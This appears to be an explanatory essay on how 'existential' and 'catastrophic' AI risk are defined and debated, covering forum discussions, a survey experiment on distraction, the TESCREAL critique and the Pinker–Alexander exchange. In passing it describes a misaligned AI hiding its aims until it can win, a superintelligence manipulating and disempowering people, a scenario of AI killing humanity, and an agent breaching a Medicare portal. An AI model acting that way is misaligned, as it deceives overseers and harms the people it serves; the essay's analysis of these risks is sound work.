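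Another LessWrong user replied that the word obscures the subject, because a bank that loses $500 million has suffered a catastrophe that has nothing to do with the end of humanity. (That loss would fall below even California's threshold.) The response was that an AI unable to cause a catastrophe of that size probably couldn't cause an existential one either, so the broader word still directs people to the right kind of work.

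That seems right about what an AI can do. But the discussion on LessWrong also raised the problem that a misaligned AI might behave well until it could win. A society that watched for rising numbers of medium-sized accidents would then see none. One participant thought that AIs that cause trouble for a civilisation and AIs that overthrow it may be quite different. If so, measures against the first kind might not help with the second. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a virus makes a terrorist attack less likely, but does nothing about an AI that can design the virus itself.

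The critic also accused Anthropic of using "catastrophic" to avoid mentioning extinction or disempowerment. That accusation was harder to sustain by the autumn of 2026, because Anthropic's policy now mentions existential threats in its definition and Hubinger has publicly given a probability that AI will kill everyone. But the definition is in a footnote, and it uses "catastrophic" for both existential threats and severe global disruption. A reader who learns that a model's catastrophic risk is low may not know whether the company means extinction, chaos in the financial system, or the 51 casualties in California's law.

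Adding "global" excludes the smallest disasters, and another participant in the discussion considered this the minimum. But people who care about several kinds of very bad outcome still lack a good word. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who didn't expect an AI takeover to kill everyone wanted a short term for anything as bad as a billion deaths or humanity losing control of its future. Others suggested "existential catastrophe", "global catastrophe", "extinction-level" and "lasting catastrophe". None quite works. A billion deaths would be neither existential nor lasting if humanity recovered, as it could, and "extinction-level" suggests that everyone dies, which the writer wanted the term to avoid.

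The forum writer who criticised the 2008 thresholds would replace such categories with estimates of how each event changes the expected value of the future. Labelling disasters by size encourages people to assume that larger disasters do proportionally more long-term damage, which nobody has shown except in extreme cases. On this view, even the 2008 financial crisis slightly raised the chance that humanity would go extinct. Such estimates would be more accurate in principle, but a legislature could hardly require a company to report how its chatbot changes the expected value of the future.

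"Catastrophic risk," the broader term, is probably better for passing laws. Someone who thinks human extinction is science fiction can still support a rule against helping terrorists make nerve gas, and neither California's definition nor New York's requires anyone to believe in superintelligence. The danger is that lawmakers will choose remedies suited only to the smaller disasters the term covers. A published safety plan and an incident report within 15 days are reasonable precautions against an accident that kills 60 people. MIRI, which expects everyone to die, wants governments to be able to shut down AI development altogether, and that will seem absurd to someone who has heard only about a risk of 50 casualties.

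## Whether talk of existential risk distracts from other harms

Many critics outside the rationalist community worry that people who hear mostly about extinction may neglect the harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring decisions, mass surveillance and fake videos. Researchers who study these harms usually call their field AI ethics, and some of them see AI safety, the field concerned with x-risk, as a rival for attention and money.

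### Finite attention

Soon after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction in 2023, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues replied in the magazine *Noema* with *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They accepted that a superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone and that some research on this was worthwhile. But they objected to making the risk a global priority, because governments pass only so many laws a year and funders and researchers can't work on everything.

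They also thought the remedies might conflict. A ban on releasing open models makes sense if the goal is to keep an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

This argument depends on extinction being very unlikely. Richards and colleagues compare it to an asteroid strike, which is so improbable that little money is spent on preventing it. They point out that AI depends on people for its power stations, mines and chip factories, much as humans depend on plants for oxygen, and they expect a superintelligence to preserve humans for that reason. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before building one.

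Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that people could still use those chances once a superintelligence existed. It might make money on financial markets and manipulate people into getting it whatever it needed. An AI that needs workers also has a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them free. The dependence argument is therefore a stronger objection to the risk of extinction than to the risk of permanent disempowerment.

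A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. Richards and colleagues would call this Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Their complaint is fair when the risk is one in a billion, but it is a poor answer to someone like Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10 percent.

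### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and all the others were American.

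One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

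The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the P-values for the number of tests. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

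| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
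| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The only clear effect is in the opposite direction, as the existential headlines in the first study made people more worried about what AI could already do.

Still, people could express worry about every risk at once in these ratings, and five headlines take only a few minutes to read. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about biased software. The control group read nothing, so testing for that effect would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

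Campaigners have found that warnings about extinction don't hold the public's attention very well. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, while concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Laws, lobbying and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, because these can shift even when people's concerns stay the same. A senator could remain just as worried about biased software and still give the year's only free committee hearing to extinction. A foundation could move half its AI budget from software bias to extinction risk without changing anyone's survey answers.

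The evidence on institutions is more limited. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that attention to one field can increase the total for both. Suppose AI ethics receives half of a $100 million budget, and alarm about extinction then doubles the budget but cuts the share for ethics to 30 percent. Funding for ethics would still rise from $50 million to $60 million.

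Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after x-risk became a big news story. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just made all of AI a big news story, so the gain might have been larger without the talk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues cite California's 2024 AI bills. The governor signed several on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which doesn't look like x-risk distracting from other harms. The example is now dated, because California and New York have since passed catastrophic-risk laws. Those laws would be evidence of distraction only if legislators dropped something else to make room for them. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on x-risk.

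Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading critic of AI companies, has called the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in those companies. In the autumn of 2026, Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* described it as a story imposed by the industry. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this strategy would be risky, because frightened voters demand regulation, and that industries such as tobacco have usually played their dangers down. However, a company could warn about future superintelligence while lobbying against rules for its current products, and a survey experiment can't detect that.

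Talk of existential risk might also distract the AI companies themselves. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argued that the real danger was mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "coming machine god" was making it worse. But an agent breaking into a system is also a small example of what people who fear an AI takeover want to prevent. Häggström quotes a 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who urged both camps to join forces because AI companies didn't know how to control their AIs, and neither camp would get what it wanted until the companies learned how.

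### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Émile Torres also criticise the movement behind the vocabulary. In a 2024 paper they named it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism and singularitarianism are older branches of transhumanism, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the argument. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among the people building it, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

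In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres writes that reducing existential risk is identical to making a "techno-utopia full of astronomical value" more likely. This is nearly true under Bostrom's definition, which counts a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity as a failure, but it is wrong for Gowers and Critch, who use the term to mean only that everyone dies. Torres also takes the possibility that everyone dies seriously. Futurism quotes a warning from Torres about a superintelligence that is told to bring about world peace and launches every nuclear weapon, because a world without people has no wars.

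Häggström calls much of the TESCREAL paper "grievance archaeology". The ancestry of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true, and an AI that kills everyone would kill the descendants of both eugenicists and their victims. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but also that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the second part.

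Häggström concedes part of their case. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction and kept racing to build more powerful AI, which fits Torres's suspicion that some safety advocates and accelerationists want a similar future. Häggström has also become less keen on using longtermist arguments in public. He thinks it is simpler to tell people that AI may kill them and their families within years, and this doesn't require them to care about people millions of years from now.

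### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp made a similar criticism from inside x-risk research. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's methods were not yet good enough and might even increase harm. In a 2024 revision, they describe the field's dominant outlook as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these views. In one survey, only 23.6 percent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, and 90 percent of the 760 who answered were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they think it is dangerous to let a small, well-funded minority decide which risks everyone else should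 take.

Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts that world in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would presumably be horrified by the war but might quite like to live in the other world.

Ord tried to avoid such disputes by leaving "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to make itself safe first, then work out what its potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that people can't protect their potential without some idea of what it is. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology would see a long halt to AI research as a threat to that potential, while someone else may see the research itself as the threat.

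The usual reply is that extinction is bad on almost any ethical view. Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of future births. People can object to being killed without being transhumanists or taking a side in population ethics.

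This reply also covers part of the broad definition. A permanent tyranny would be terrible for the people living under it, and most ethical views would condemn an AI that took control of humanity's future without consent. But the reply doesn't cover the peaceful billion years, or a comfortable Solar System in a universe that belongs to AIs. Those count as catastrophes only if one gives great weight to achievements or lives that will never exist. Longtermists can answer that future people can't vote and that a democracy of the living may neglect them. That is a reason to consider future people's interests, but it doesn't show that they would want galaxies.

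Cremer and Kemp would therefore study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. They want citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking, through organised public deliberation as well as surveys.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Benthall, who wondered in September 2026 what could be "similarly bad" to extinction, also complained that nobody had properly described the risk. He used a standard formula:

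R = H × E × V

*H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people. The risk is then 0.01 × 8.2 billion × 0.1, or 8.2 million expected deaths.

For human extinction, Benthall takes the exposure to be all human life from the catastrophe until the Sun burns out. He finds the hazard much harder to identify. "AI" is too vague for him, and if someone uses AI to design a lethal virus, the direct hazard is the virus. He argues that if such a virus is possible, people would probably invent it eventually without AI. He would therefore spend more on public health and make the creators of dangerous viruses liable for the harm.

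Those measures make sense whether or not AI is involved, but AI could increase the number of people who can make the virus. If 100 experts can make it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of deciding to, the yearly risk is about 0.01 percent. If AI gives a million people the same ability, and they are no more malicious than the experts, the yearly risk rises to about 63 percent.

Benthall's formula is most useful for showing when a discussion has changed subject. On the morning Benthall wrote, Hinton had told the BBC that anyone who wondered what life was like when you weren't the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. In Hinton's scenario, AI itself is the hazard, and people stand to lose their control over the world, which might happen without anyone dying. Benthall wants historians and social scientists to study how vulnerable humanity is to domination, and whether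 people could sabotage the supply of energy and parts that AI needs.

People who know the literature would count permanent disempowerment as "similarly bad", but Benthall is right that an ordinary reader wouldn't learn this from the phrase. Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides of the debate use terms just as loosely, often treating "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which is clearer but leaves out outcomes where people survive without control, as in Hinton's comparison with chickens.

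### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous but not that it is likely to kill everyone. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He added in the subtitle that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

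Pinker (2026) answered at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It begins with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then decides that people are in its way, infects nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker responds with the heading "Really? Really?" He notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points".

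He also mentions that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. That is the year AI takes over AI research. A reader could easily mistake it for the predicted date of extinction, but the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

Pinker regards intelligence as a mechanism rather than an elixir, so more of it wouldn't automatically give a machine power over everything. He also questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that power would be useful even to an AI with no natural desire to dominate. That answers his point about motives but doesn't establish how much power intelligence can obtain.

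In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judges the exchange in Rand's voice. She gives Pinker a point for his remark about moods and Alexander a point for defending calculation, but thinks the calculations are nonsense until somebody defines "superintelligence". She notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's earlier advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off: "don't build one." MIRI gives governments the same advice about superintelligence, because it doesn't expect AI companies to follow that advice on their own.
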